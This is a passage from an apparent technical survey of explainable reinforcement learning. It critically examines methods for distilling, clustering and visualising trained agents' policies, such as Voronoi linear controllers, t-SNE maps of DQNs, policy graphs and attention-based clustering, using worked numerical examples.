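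Vincze and colleagues interpret controller 4 as moving the arm away from the target. They suggest that controller 3, which has a similar tendency, builds up momentum for later steps. That may be right, but the formulas don't show it. The same torque can move the fingertip up or down, depending on how the arm is bent.

### Copying a network into cells

Other researchers distil a trained network instead. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies with Voronoi State Partitioning*, divide the state space into Voronoi cells and fit one linear controller to each. Their method starts with a single cell. It goes through the states of a recorded episode and compares the linear controller's actions with the network's. When the average squared difference within a cell passes a threshold, the current state becomes the centre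 of a new cell if it is far enough from the old centre. The method also merges neighbouring cells whose formulas are nearly the same.

They tested this on two tasks with only two state variables each. MountainCar is a simpler version of Curran's valley task, in which the car has to reverse up the left slope to gain enough speed to climb the right one. The distilled policies averaged a return of 93.53 over 40 repetitions of the procedure, and the network averaged 93.48. The best distilled policy had 32 cells.

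The copies did worse in SimpleGoal, where an agent in a square room has to reach one corner without falling into a pit in the middle. They averaged 12.7 over 85 repetitions, compared with the network's 16.6. About 13% of the test episodes had unusually low returns, averaging −8.0. An agent loses 10 points if it falls into the pit, and Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the copies failed to avoid it in several important states.

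The printed formulas for the best SimpleGoal policy, which has 13 cells, make it possible to find one of these mistakes by hand. The pit covers the square from 0.4 to 0.6 in both coordinates. One cell has its centre at (0.425, 0.568), and its controller is

horizontal command = −1.267x + 0.966y − 0.056

vertical command = −0.281x − 0.967y − 0.702.

The task limits commands to between −1 and 1, and a command of 1 moves the agent by 0.1. An agent at (0.35, 0.55), to the left of the pit, gets commands of 0.03 and −1.33, so it moves down to about (0.353, 0.45) and passes the pit safely. An agent at (0.5, 0.65), just above the pit, gets −0.06 and −1.47, so it moves down to about (0.494, 0.55) and falls in. The cell contains both states, but moving down is safe only from the first. The collision example had the same problem, but here a person could use the formulas to discover it before the agent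 did any damage.

### Letting the critic choose where to split

A difference between two actions may be harmless in one state and disastrous in another. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, therefore use a second network that many deep learning algorithms train alongside the policy. This *critic* estimates the action value Q(s, a). The new method works as follows:

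1. Record 100 episodes of the trained network's states and actions.
2. Fit a linear controller to the recorded actions in each cell, starting with one cell for everything.
3. In each cell, select the states that are farther from the centre than a chosen minimum distance.
4. Calculate what the linear controller would do in each of these states, and use the critic to estimate the value of that action. Keep the states with the lowest values.
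5. Group these states with k-means, choosing the number of groups by silhouette score. The group averages become the centres of new cells, up to a fixed limit.
6. Assign all the states to their nearest centres again, and repeat from step 2.

The critic is supposed to find states where the linear controller performs badly, but a low value can also mean that the situation is bad whatever the robot does. Suppose the network's action and the controller's action both have a value of 2 in one state, while in another the network's action has a value of 50 and the controller's has a value of 20. The method would pick the first state before the second, although the controller's action in the first is no worse than the network's. Ranking states by the difference between the two values would avoid this. The method is also not very selective, since it keeps the lowest-valued 50 to 80 percent of the eligible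 states, depending on the task.

Deproost and colleagues compared this with a version that places new centres at random. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

| Task | Return of the network | Return with critic | Return with random centres | Controllers with critic | Controllers with random centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
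| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The critic mainly made the policy smaller. The policy used between a third and about half as many controllers as with random placement, for similar returns on the first three tasks. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, its return was also higher. But the copy's return there was still 28% below the network's, compared with 3% on MountainCar.

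The BipedalWalker policy is also too large to read. The state has 24 numbers and the robot has four motors, so each controller has 4 × 25 = 100 coefficients and each centre has 24 coordinates. The 117 cells together have about 14,500 numbers. Deproost and colleagues noticed that many centres had horizontal speeds near 0.2 or 0.7 but couldn't explain why, because 22 other variables might be involved. LunarLander was easier to interpret. Its centres were concentrated around the height where the descent begins and at ground level, where landing requires more careful control.

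The number of cells depends partly on the minimum distance the designer chooses. On SimpleGoal, a distance of 0.3 gave nine cells, and 0.6 gave three that meet inside the pit. The three-cell version is simple to describe, since the two upper cells send the agent counterclockwise around the pit and the lower one sends it clockwise. Unlike the prototypes of Akrour, Tateo and Peters, the centres are averages and may not be possible states. But they only mark out the cells, and no action requires the agent to adopt them as poses.

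### The force on the car

Deproost and colleagues also present a three-cell policy for MountainCar. The car's position, x, ranges from −1.2 to 0.6, and its velocity, v, ranges from −0.07 to 0.07. Positive values point right, and the task limits the force to between −1 and 1.

| Cell | Force | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −8.972x + 30.034v − 6.660 | x = −0.880, v = 0.002 |
| Middle | −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567 | x = −0.573, v = 0 |
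| Right | 1 | x = −0.175, v = 0.044 |

(The paper prints the last position as −175, which is evidently a misprint.)

If the car is at rest at x = −0.573, near the bottom of the valley, the middle formula gives 1.058 + 0 − 1.567 = −0.51, so the car moves left. At x = −0.76 and v = −0.02, it is in the left cell, where the force is 6.819 − 0.601 − 6.660 = −0.44 and keeps pushing it up the slope. If it comes to rest at x = −0.85, the left cell's formula gives 7.626 − 6.660 = 0.97, and the car heads back down. When it passes x = −0.573 again at v = 0.03, the middle formula gives 1.058 + 1.198 − 1.567 = 0.69. The force now points right, although the position is the same as at the start. In the right-hand cell, the car pushes right with full force.

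The middle formula therefore amounts to pushing the car in the direction it's moving, or left if it's nearly at rest. A person could check this rule and predict what the car would do from a different starting point.

How much a variable can change the force depends on its range within the cell as well as its coefficient. In the left cell, the coefficient on velocity is more than three times the coefficient on position, but position varies by about 0.47 and velocity by only 0.14, so each can change the force by about 4.2. In the middle cell, velocity has a much larger effect than position.

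In a policy with many small cells, even the sign of a coefficient may mean little. The 32-cell policy from 2025 has one cell centred at x = −0.592 and another at x = −0.463, both with zero velocity. The first cell's formula is −0.375x + 3.004v − 1.205, and the second's is 1.664x + 2.371v − 0.211. Both give a force of −0.98 at their centres, even though their weights on position have opposite signs. Position hardly varies within such a small cell, so many combinations of weight and constant probably fit the network's actions about equally well.

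### Do small copying errors add up?

Akrour, Tateo and Peters argue that researchers should learn a readable policy directly rather than copy a network, because a copy's errors compound. A copy that makes a small mistake may end up in a state the network never visited. It has no examples to follow there, so it's more likely to make another mistake and move further from the states the network did visit.

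Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, never recovers, and loses one point on every step from then on. Its expected loss is about 0.5 points over 10 steps and about 2 points over 20, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the loss. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that this quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case without further assumptions, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in any state it reaches. For discounted tasks, *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives a bound proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², the same factor as in the bound for grouping states with similar values.

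Copying errors may be a bigger problem for robots, since their actions vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that seem well behaved. It also proves that simple copying avoids this growth if the expert's examples are spread out enough. Deproost and colleagues train their copies only on episodes in which the network is in control, so the data may contain few examples of how to recover from a copy's mistakes.

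Copying errors don't necessarily compound. In MountainCar, an episode can last up to 1,000 steps, but the copies lost at most 3% of the network's return on average. A car that is slightly too slow can roll back and try again, whereas in SimpleGoal one wrong step into the pit ends the episode. The effect of a copying error therefore depends on whether the agent can recover from it, as well as on how long the task lasts.

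The BipedalWalker result is what we would expect if the objection is right, because a robot that stumbles may fall before it can correct itself. But a hundred linear controllers may also be too simple to imitate the network well, even in the states the network visits. Random placement used three times as many controllers and did worse, which suggests that adding controllers isn't enough. Those controllers may have been in the wrong places, though, and each had less data. Deproost and colleagues report only the returns. A better test would measure how often the copy disagrees with the network, both in the states the network visits and in the states the copy reaches. A large gap would suggest that the copy's errors compound.

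The second part of the objection is that a simple policy may need a different strategy. If a robot limited to ten rules can crawl but not run, copying a runner will make it fall, while trial and error could teach it to crawl. Akrour, Tateo and Peters write that direct learning puts the best policy of a given readable form "within reach of the learning algorithm". Their results show that the algorithm may still fail to find it. If three clusters are enough for Hopper's gait, a three-cluster policy that hops exists, but they couldn't train one from the start.

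None of these studies trained the same kind of readable policy both ways on the same task, and all used simulated robots, so they don't show which approach produces better controllers.

The choice also depends on whether the readable policy will replace the network or only describe it. For a replacement, performance matters more than close imitation, and the 2025 MountainCar copies performed as well as the original. If the copy only describes the network, the network still controls the robot, so a mistake in the copy about one decision doesn't affect the next. But errors compound again if someone uses the copy to predict where the robot will be a hundred steps later, because each predicted state depends on the one before. The returns in these experiments measure how well a copy performs as a replacement, so they are weak evidence of how accurately it describes the network.

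## What does clustering reveal about an agent that is already trained?

Clustering a trained agent's states can reveal the stages of its strategy and some of its mistakes. For example, it helped researchers see that one game-playing network digs a tunnel early in each game, and that another never learned the value of the divers it had to rescue. Most of these clustering methods only describe the agent, and few researchers have checked the descriptions by using the clusters to control it.

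### Reading a game-playing network by hand

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn to play Atari games from the screen image. The last hidden layer of a DQN describes each state with 512 numbers, called activations, and the network computes each action value as a weighted sum of them. Two states with nearly the same activations therefore have nearly the same estimated action values. The reverse doesn't always hold, because different activations can produce the same weighted sums.

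The researchers recorded the activations for 120,000 states of each game and reduced them to two coordinates, so each state became a point on a map. They coloured the points by features they computed separately, such as the player's position or the number of lives left, and clicked on points to see the matching screen. Then they divided the map into clusters and named them by hand.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. In three of the clusters, the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Once it entered these clusters, it stayed there until it had finished the tunnel. It then moved to clusters where the ball mostly bounces above the bricks, which scores quickly with little risk of losing the ball. Another cluster came from a bug that lets the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high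 values as the other tunnel states. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network organises states by what happens next and not only by how they look.

In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies and has to bring six divers to the surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent scored about 5,000 points, while human experts score about 100,000. States with a diver on board formed their own clusters, but their values were no higher than those of other states. The values varied with the oxygen level and the number of enemies. The agent never collected more than two divers, and it sometimes shot at them. Shooting earns an immediate reward, but the reward for collecting divers comes much later. A count would have shown that the agent rarely collected divers, but the map also showed that the network distinguished states with a diver on board without assigning them higher values.

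In Pacman, the agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order, and one cluster contained states in which it hid from the ghosts in a corner. States with a visible bonus box worth 100 points had low values. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure, which capped every reward at 1, so the agent got no more reward for the box than for an ordinary brick.

### How t-SNE draws the map

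The map comes from *t-SNE* (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. PCA computes coordinates with a fixed formula, but t-SNE moves points around until states with similar activations are close together:

1. *Measure closeness between the original states.* For each state, the algorithm gives every other state a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their activations, and scales the weights so that they add up to 1. With σ = 1, two neighbours at distances of 1 and 3 get 98% and 2%. Each state has its own σ, which the algorithm sets so that all states have the same effective number of neighbours. The designer chooses this number, the *perplexity*. Averaging the weights in both directions and rescaling gives each pair a closeness p.
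2. *Measure closeness on the map.* The algorithm places the points at random and gives each pair a weight of 1/(1 + D²), where D is their distance on the map. Scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives each pair a closeness q.
3. *Move the points.* Small steps reduce the sum of p log(p/q) over all pairs.

This sum mainly penalises separating neighbours. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 adds 0.23 to it, while a pair with p = 0.001 and q = 0.01 changes it by about 0.002. The map is therefore better at keeping neighbours together than at showing how different two distant states are.

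The size of a cluster on the map is a poor guide to how varied its states are. Suppose two well-separated clusters have the same number of states, but the states in one are ten times as far apart. The algorithm gives the more spread-out cluster a σ ten times as large, which makes the weights in both clusters the same, so the two clusters appear about the same size on the map.

The gaps between clusters can also be misleading. With σ = 1, a state at a distance of 10 gets a weight of about 10⁻²², and one at a distance of 20 gets about 10⁻⁸⁷. Both weights are practically zero, so the difference in distance has almost no effect on how far away the algorithm draws each state.

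The map can also change from one run to the next. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, drew t-SNE maps of nearly 25,000 states from CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. The layout changed drastically when they halved the number of states or changed the random seed. The maps also split groups into many small patches, whereas the researchers' own projection kept those groups whole.

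These distortions affect only some of what Zahavy and colleagues found. The researchers relied on the layout to decide where one cluster ends and the next begins, but the screen images and the order in which the agent visits states don't depend on it.

### A small model of the agent's strategy

Reading a map by hand is slow and requires experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) automated it by building a *semi-aggregated MDP*, a small model whose states are clusters and whose actions are *skills*. Each skill is the whole stretch of play that takes the agent from one cluster to another. A person can then follow a few long moves instead of thousands of button presses.

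Baram and colleagues described each state by its two t-SNE coordinates and the network's value estimate, then clustered the states with a time-aware version of k-means. Ordinary k-means assigns each state to the nearest centre. The time-aware version assigns it to the centre with the smallest total squared distance to that state, the w states before it and the w states after it. Suppose the centres are at 0 and 10, and the agent passes through 2, 6 and 3. Ordinary k-means would assign the state at 6 to the centre at 10. With w = 1, the squared distances add up to 4 + 36 + 9 = 49 for the centre at 0 and 64 + 16 + 49 = 129 for the centre at 10, so the state joins the first cluster. This avoids clusters that the agent enters for only a moment.

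The rest of the model comes from the recorded games, which show how long each skill takes, how much reward it earns and how often the agent chooses it. The researchers ignored visits shorter than two steps and transitions with a probability below 10%.

The clusters depend on how the states are described. Zahavy and colleagues show this with a maze in which an agent fetches a ball and brings it back. The routes out and back overlap, so clusters based on position mix two opposite behaviours. The researchers separated them by mirroring the return journey, replacing the coordinate x with 2L − x once the agent has the ball, where L is the width of the maze. If L = 10, for example, x = 3 becomes 17. They knew the task well enough to choose this transformation, and they argue that a DQN learns a similar separation by itself.

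### How accurate was the small model?

Baram and colleagues built 77 models, one for each combination of 15 to 25 clusters and a value of w from 1 to 7. They ranked the models by four criteria and chose the first to appear near the top of all four rankings. One criterion is how well the model's values match the network's. The other three favour compact clusters, long stays in each cluster and predictable moves between them.

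None of 10,000 models with random clusters beat the chosen one on any criterion. But random clusters are a weak baseline because they are neither compact nor stable. Ordinary k-means would have been a stronger one.

The researchers also checked the model in three other ways:

- *Values.* They computed each cluster's value from the recorded rewards and transitions, and compared it with the network's average estimate for that cluster. The two were very similar. However, they had already used this match to select the model, and an average can hide large differences within a cluster.
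- *Recommended moves.* For each cluster, they worked out which skill had the highest value in the model. In most clusters, the agent scored better in games where it chose that skill more often.
- *Good and bad games.* The recommended moves matched the agent's behaviour in its best games more closely than in its worst ones.

A final experiment tested whether the model could be used to detect games that were going badly. The researchers divided 100 games into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and estimated separate transition probabilities for each. They then monitored 60 new games and stopped a game once its moves looked more like those of the low-scoring group.

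| Game | Average score, all games | Average score, games not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 |

The average rose because the stopped games no longer counted. Nobody took over those games, though Baram and colleagues call the result a performance improvement. The experiment does show that moves between clusters contain information about how well the agent is playing, at least in Breakout and Seaquest. A simpler alarm, such as a drop in the network's own value estimate, might have worked as well, but the researchers don't report trying one.

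None of these checks measured how often the model predicts the agent's next action. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the model reveals little about what the agent does during a skill, and that any flaws in the clusters carry over to the skills. They clustered points on a t-SNE map, so distortions in the map can carry over too.

### Abstract policy graphs

In 2019 Nicholay Topin and Manuela Veloso proposed the *abstract policy graph*, a diagram in which each node is a group of states and each arrow shows how likely the agent is to move from one group to another. Saulières explains that Topin and Veloso group states by the action the agent takes and by which features of the state matter most. Each node can therefore be labeled with a single action. Building the graph requires the policy, a value function and recorded experience.

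A graph for the box-pushing robot might have three nodes:

| Node | Action | To "centred" | To "slipping left" | To "no contact" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | Go forward | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Slipping left | Turn left | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| No contact | Turn right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A person can use this graph to predict the robot's behaviour. If the box is centred, the chance that the robot has lost it two steps later is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Over a long run, the robot spends about 88% of its time with the box centred, 9% with it slipping and 3.5% without contact.

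These predictions can be wrong in a particular state because, as in an abstract MDP, each probability is an average over all the states in a node. If the robot always recovers from a slip on open floor but always loses the box when it slips beside a wall, the 20% in the table is wrong in both places.

The graph also describes only what the agent currently does. An abstract MDP has transition probabilities for every action, but this graph has them only for the action on each node's label, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the robot turned right when the box slipped left.

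Leaving out rare transitions makes a graph easier to read but can hide failures. The 10% cutoff that Baram and colleagues used would keep every arrow in this example. But if the robot lost the box after only 5% of slips, the cutoff would remove the arrow to "no contact", and the graph would show a robot that never fails.

Saulières's survey of papers up to 2024 places such methods among explanations of a whole policy, rather than of a single action or sequence of events. Of the about 175 works it covers that explain whole policies, only 16 build graphs of abstract states, cluster states or visualise a DQN's latent space, while 27 use decision trees. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in an earlier work, also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, that people can understand such a summary if they understand the rule for grouping states and the model built on the groups.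 They add that Topin and Veloso's method needs yes/no features, which many tasks don't have.

### Grouping states by what the policy pays attention to

*ASAP* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2023) criticizes earlier policy graphs because a person looking at one may not know what its nodes represent. It also points out that grouping states by action leads to circular explanations, such as that the agent turns left because it is in the "turn left" group. *ASAP* therefore groups states by *attention maps*, which score each feature of a state from 0 to 1 by how much it affects the policy's choice.

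The method tests importance by replacing features with those of a *baseline* state, usually the start of the task. If s is the state, b the baseline and g the attention map, the masked state is

ŝ = b + g × (s − b),

calculated separately for each feature. In Mountain Car, the car starts near position −0.5 with no velocity. For a car at position −0.8 with velocity 0.03, an attention map of 0 for position and 1 for velocity gives a masked state of −0.5 and 0.03. If the policy chooses the same action in both, its choice didn't depend on the difference in position.

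One neural network assigns each state to a cluster, and a second component gives each cluster an attention map. Training minimises

(change in the policy's action probabilities)² + λ₁ × (uncertainty about cluster membership) + λ₂ × (total attention).

The last term favours maps that use few features. The policy itself doesn't change.

Zero attention to a feature doesn't mean that the policy would ignore a change in it. In one Mountain Car cluster, position and velocity both had zero attention because the policy acts there as it does at the start.

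To measure fidelity, Bekkemoen and Langseth ran the agent with one fixed action per cluster in place of its policy. They compared their clusters with k-means clusters of the network's activations and of the states. The table shows average returns over 100 episodes, where higher is better.

| Task | Clusters | Original policy | Attention clusters | Activation clusters | State clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
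| Mountain Car | 5 | −114 | −133 | −114 | −200 |
| Cart Pole | 5 | 500 | 500 | 201 | 44 |
| Acrobot (swinging a two-part arm upwards) | 10 | −73 | −96 | −89 | −500 |
| Flappy Bird | 11 | 480 | 458 | 2 | 2 |
| Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot) | 10 | 306 | 338 | 310 | 51 |

The attention clusters came close to the original policy on most tasks. This is most impressive in Flappy Bird, where flapping at slightly the wrong moment makes the bird hit a pipe. Grouping states by their raw numbers failed on almost every task, which supports the earlier point that similar states don't always require similar actions.

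As with distilled controllers, return is an imperfect measure of fidelity. On Swimmer, the clusters achieved a higher return than the policy they were supposed to describe, so they can't have matched it exactly. Bekkemoen and Langseth also chose the number of clusters by inspecting the results of several runs by hand, which may have favoured their method.

The clusters overlapped a lot in the original state space, with silhouette scores from 0.06 to 0.23. These scores were still the best or second best on every task among the methods that didn't cluster the states directly.

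The attention maps show which features affect the policy, but not why. In one Flappy Bird cluster where the bird flaps, the policy used the bird's rotation but not its vertical velocity. Bekkemoen and Langseth suggest this is because a flap changes the velocity instantly. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Clustering paths through latent space

Another way to look for an agent's strategy is to cluster sections of its path instead of separate states. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, did this for a car in a continuous version of Mountain Car. They started the car from 100 different positions and velocities and recorded the 64 activations in the network's second-to-last layer at every step. Because 13 principal components explained 99.9% of the variance, they reduced the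 activations to 13 dimensions with PaCMAP, a method designed to preserve both local and large-scale structure. They then used TRACLUS to cut the paths wherever they changed sharply and group similar pieces.

Clustering after the reduction produced 42 clusters, compared with 17 without it. Some of the 17 mixed several behaviours, such as accelerating left and accelerating right. But more clusters will usually separate more behaviours, so the comparison doesn't show that the reduction itself helped. The car's original state has only two numbers, so even the 13 coordinates are a longer description.

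The clusters led Remman and Lekkas to examine a region where the car has barely enough energy to reach the goal. From one starting point there, the car accelerated right as if to climb directly, then rolled back. When they forced it to accelerate left for the first step, its return rose from 17 to 22. From another starting point, forcing it to accelerate right for three steps raised the return from 37 to 41. Each step reduces the return by one point, so these changes shortened the runs by five and four steps.

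The improvements confirm that the policy made two small mistakes. They are weak evidence for the clusters, because they come from two hand-picked episodes, and Remman and Lekkas used their own knowledge of the task to find the corrections. They acknowledge that this knowledge alone could have revealed the mistakes in such a simple task. They did not measure how accurately the clusters describe the policy.

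### Clustering descriptions of what happened

*CODEX* (Mathes, Inman and colleagues, 2023) clusters sentences that describe what happens in an episode. A program writes these sentences by filling in templates, producing, for example, "The door is open" or "The player picks up the key". A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups the vectors. The program then picks one or more sentences from each cluster as a summary. The researchers tried this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors and keys, and in simplified tasks from the strategy game StarCraft II.

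Mathes and colleagues grouped 145 sentences from one MiniGrid episode into 9 clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.97, and produced an 11-sentence summary that included picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. For one StarCraft II episode, they grouped 530 sentences into 12 clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.61, and produced a 15-sentence summary. High silhouette scores are easy to get here because sentences from the same template are already almost identical. Mathes and colleagues judged the summaries by reading them and did not measure fidelity.

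A summary of this kind describes events but not how the agent chose its actions. Two agents that took the same route for different reasons would get the same summary. The summary can also omit rare events. In the StarCraft II episode, the algorithm discarded as noise sentences about units forming and leaving groups, until the researchers lowered the minimum cluster size from 20 to 10.

Mathes and colleagues also clustered the agent's latent states. In a MiniGrid episode, these formed three clusters, with boundaries around the moments when the agent picked up the key and opened the door. In StarCraft II, the algorithm found no clusters in any episode. The researchers suggest this was because the task was more complex and the agent had trained for less time.

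### Building the clusters into the network

Zhang and colleagues train the clusters together with the agent. Their module uses a small network to reduce the state's features to two dimensions, then clusters the result and adds a code for the current cluster back into the features. After training, this network always puts the same state in the same place, so halving the number of recorded states doesn't rearrange the map. Comparing the map's stability with that of t-SNE is a little unfair, however, because retraining the whole agent could produce a different map.

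They used Procgen games, which generate new levels, so that states with the same meaning could look different. The table compares trained and untrained networks.

| Game | Chance of changing cluster at each step, untrained | Trained | Pixel distance from cluster average, untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 0.28 | 0.11 | 77 | 100 |
| Jumper | 0.58 | 0.22 | 105 | 110 |
| Ninja | 0.27 | 0.27 | 88 | 142 |

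Training made the states within a cluster look less alike in all three games. In FruitBot and Jumper, the agent also stayed in each cluster longer. This is good evidence that the clusters reflect more than appearance. But the module also pulls features into tighter groups during training, so an ordinary network might not form the same clusters. Agents trained with the module scored about as well as ordinary ones, but the module can't be used to explain an agent already trained without it.

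The evidence for what the clusters mean is Zhang and colleagues' own reading of images and videos, along with ratings by 15 people. They didn't measure fidelity by replacing the policy with the clusters, but they did test what some of the clusters depend on.

### Does the name fit?

In Ninja, the agent runs to the right and scores by touching a mushroom at the end of the level. Zhang and colleagues described one cluster as moving towards the right edge and touching the mushroom. When they looked at individual states, they found that the agent entered this cluster when the right-hand wall came into view, whether or not a mushroom was on the screen. In one episode without a visible mushroom, the agent stayed in the cluster and walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time. "Near the mushroom" and "near the right-hand wall" describe almost the same states in an ordinary game, so watching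 more ordinary games might never show which name is right.

An analyst who names a cluster after looking at its members has a description that fits those members but hasn't tested it. Colouring the map by a feature computed in advance, as Zahavy and colleagues did, is somewhat better because the feature doesn't depend on the analyst's impression of the cluster. But with enough features to choose from, one will probably match the cluster by chance.

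A cluster's name also has to exclude states outside the cluster. Suppose a cluster contains 100 of 1,000 recorded states, and an analyst names it "low oxygen" because 90 of the 100 fit. If 450 of the other 900 states also have low oxygen, someone using the name to find the cluster's members would pick 540 states, and only 90, or one in six, would be correct. To test the name fairly, the analyst could fix it first, then have someone else use it to sort states from new episodes.

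Even a name that passes this test may describe something that only accompanies the real cause. Milani and colleagues warn against presenting correlations as causes, and against plausible stories that don't reflect how the agent makes decisions. Changing the suspected cause is a stronger test. In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot using a radar that shows the carrot's direction and distance. Zhang and colleagues suspected that one cluster depended on the radar and not on the sight of the carrot, so they erased the carrot from an image. The altered state stayed in the same cluster.

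They conclude that the cluster depends on the radar alone, but the experiment shows only that the carrot wasn't necessary in that one image. To show that the radar matters, they would also have to change the radar while leaving the carrot in place and see whether the state moves to another cluster.

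## Why might a cluster or coordinate mean nothing to a person?

Some clusters and coordinates have no good name because the algorithms that produce them group or arrange states by variation, closeness or similar value, which don't have to match any category that people use. An analyst can instead build the groups from concepts that already have names. But someone has to supply those concepts, and anyone who relies on them loses the distinctions they leave out.

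### Coordinates that mix or rotate

A coordinate may combine unrelated quantities, like the principal component that added up a joint's angle, speed and motor temperature. PCA combines variables that rise and fall together in the recorded data, whatever the reason. Making the coordinates statistically independent doesn't solve this, as Lesort and colleagues point out. For example, if x and y are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, then x + y and x − y are independent too.

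Keeping only the largest principal components can also discard information the network uses. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small neural network that had learned to detect one easy feature and one hard one. When the researchers kept only the first two principal components of its internal activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It did better than chance on the hard feature only when they kept at least four. Someone who plotted the first two components might have wrongly concluded that the network had not learned the hard feature.

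Coordinates can contain exactly the right information and still be hard to read, because the readable axes are only one choice among infinitely many. Suppose a robot is at x = 3 and y = 4, and its controller computes the command 2x + y = 10. A learned encoder might instead output u = 0.8x + 0.6y = 4.8 and v = −0.6x + 0.8y = 1.4. The controller can then compute the same command as 2.2u − 0.4v = 10. The two formulas agree at every position, and the distances between states are the same in both sets of coordinates, so neither the reward nor a distance-based clustering algorithm favours x and y over u and v. PCA usually produces one particular rotation because it ranks directions by variance. But if a robot visits every part of a square room equally often, all directions have the same variance, and the axes depend on chance differences in the data.

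Comparing the coordinates with known positions can undo a rotation, but it can't recover a variable that the reduction has dropped.

### Boundaries nobody can picture

BipedalWalker's state has 24 variables, so the boundary between two k-means clusters is a flat 23-dimensional surface where a weighted sum of the 24 variables equals a threshold. With ten clusters, a single cluster can have nine of these boundaries. A plot of two variables shows a boundary only for fixed values of the other 22, and changing any of those values can move it.

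Intuitions from simple plots can also be wrong when data has many dimensions. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) illustrates this with the normal distribution. With one variable, about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the average, so the average looks like a typical case. With 24 independent variables, the typical distance from the average is about 4.9 standard deviations, and only about 3 in 10 trillion points lie within one. A cluster's average may therefore be far from every state the agent visits. The same paper lists the "seductive allure of visualization" among the obstacles to reliable interpretability research.

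The geometric boundary between clusters may not be where the agent changes its behaviour, either. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) groups states by their Shapley values, which divide the responsibility for an action among the features of the state. The method then looks for boundary points, which are equally far from two cluster centres. Distance alone doesn't determine which action the policy takes at such a point, so the researchers find the corresponding states, check which action the trained policy takes in each, and fit decision trees or regression models to the results.

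### Arbitrary numbers and misleading scores

Suppose a robot visits all parts of a 12-metre hallway equally often. With two clusters, k-means puts the boundary at 6 metres. With three, it puts the boundaries at 4 and 8 metres. The 5-metre point is therefore grouped with the 1-metre point when there are two clusters, but with the 7-metre point when there are three. Nothing in the hallway changes at these boundaries, so an analyst trying to name the clusters would find no difference between them except position.

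Some tasks do have a right number of groups, though the designer may not know it. In *STRIPS-WM*, Ajith and Chamzas (2026) grouped images of a simulated dinner table so that a robot could plan how to rearrange the objects. Their data contained 101 different arrangements. They tried k-means with six cluster counts from 60 to 200, and 100 gave the best plans. With 60 or 80 clusters, their software couldn't find a usable model in the five minutes they allowed.

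The choice of algorithm also affects how consistent the groups are. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) measured this consistency across many datasets. A common version of k-means and one form of spectral clustering gave the most consistent groups on average, while a method that repeatedly merges the two groups with the closest members gave the least consistent ones when the data changed. But a consistent grouping can still mean nothing to a person. In the hallway, for example, k-means with two clusters would put the boundary near 6 metres every time.

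The silhouette score measures how compact and separate the clusters are, so a high score doesn't show that a cluster means something to a person. Bekkemoen and Langseth note that it also favours round clusters. Their results let us compare the score with how well an agent performs when it takes one fixed action per cluster. The table covers six ways of clustering by information from the policy, such as its activations or the features it uses.

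| Task | Highest silhouette score | Return of those clusters | Highest return | Silhouette score of those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.226 | −133 | −114 | 0.045 |
| Cart Pole | 0.134 | 50 | 500 | 0.127 |
| Acrobot | 0.120 | −89 | −89 | 0.120 |
| Flappy Bird | 0.142 | 2 | 458 | 0.103 |
| Swimmer | 0.133 | 310 | 338 | 0.101 |

The clusters with the highest silhouette score produced the best controller only in Acrobot. In Cart Pole, two sets of clusters had almost the same score, but one gave ten times the return of the other.

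### Same function, different appearance

Suppose a robot is in a hallway with a dead battery and just enough backup power for its radio. On another day, it is in a kitchen with a full battery and a jammed arm. In either state, calling for help gives a reward of −1, and a technician then gets the robot working again, which is worth 10 from the next step on. With γ = 0.9, calling is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Any other action only delays the call by one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Every action has the same value in both states, so the equal-optimal-values test merges them, and the agent loses nothing by the merge.

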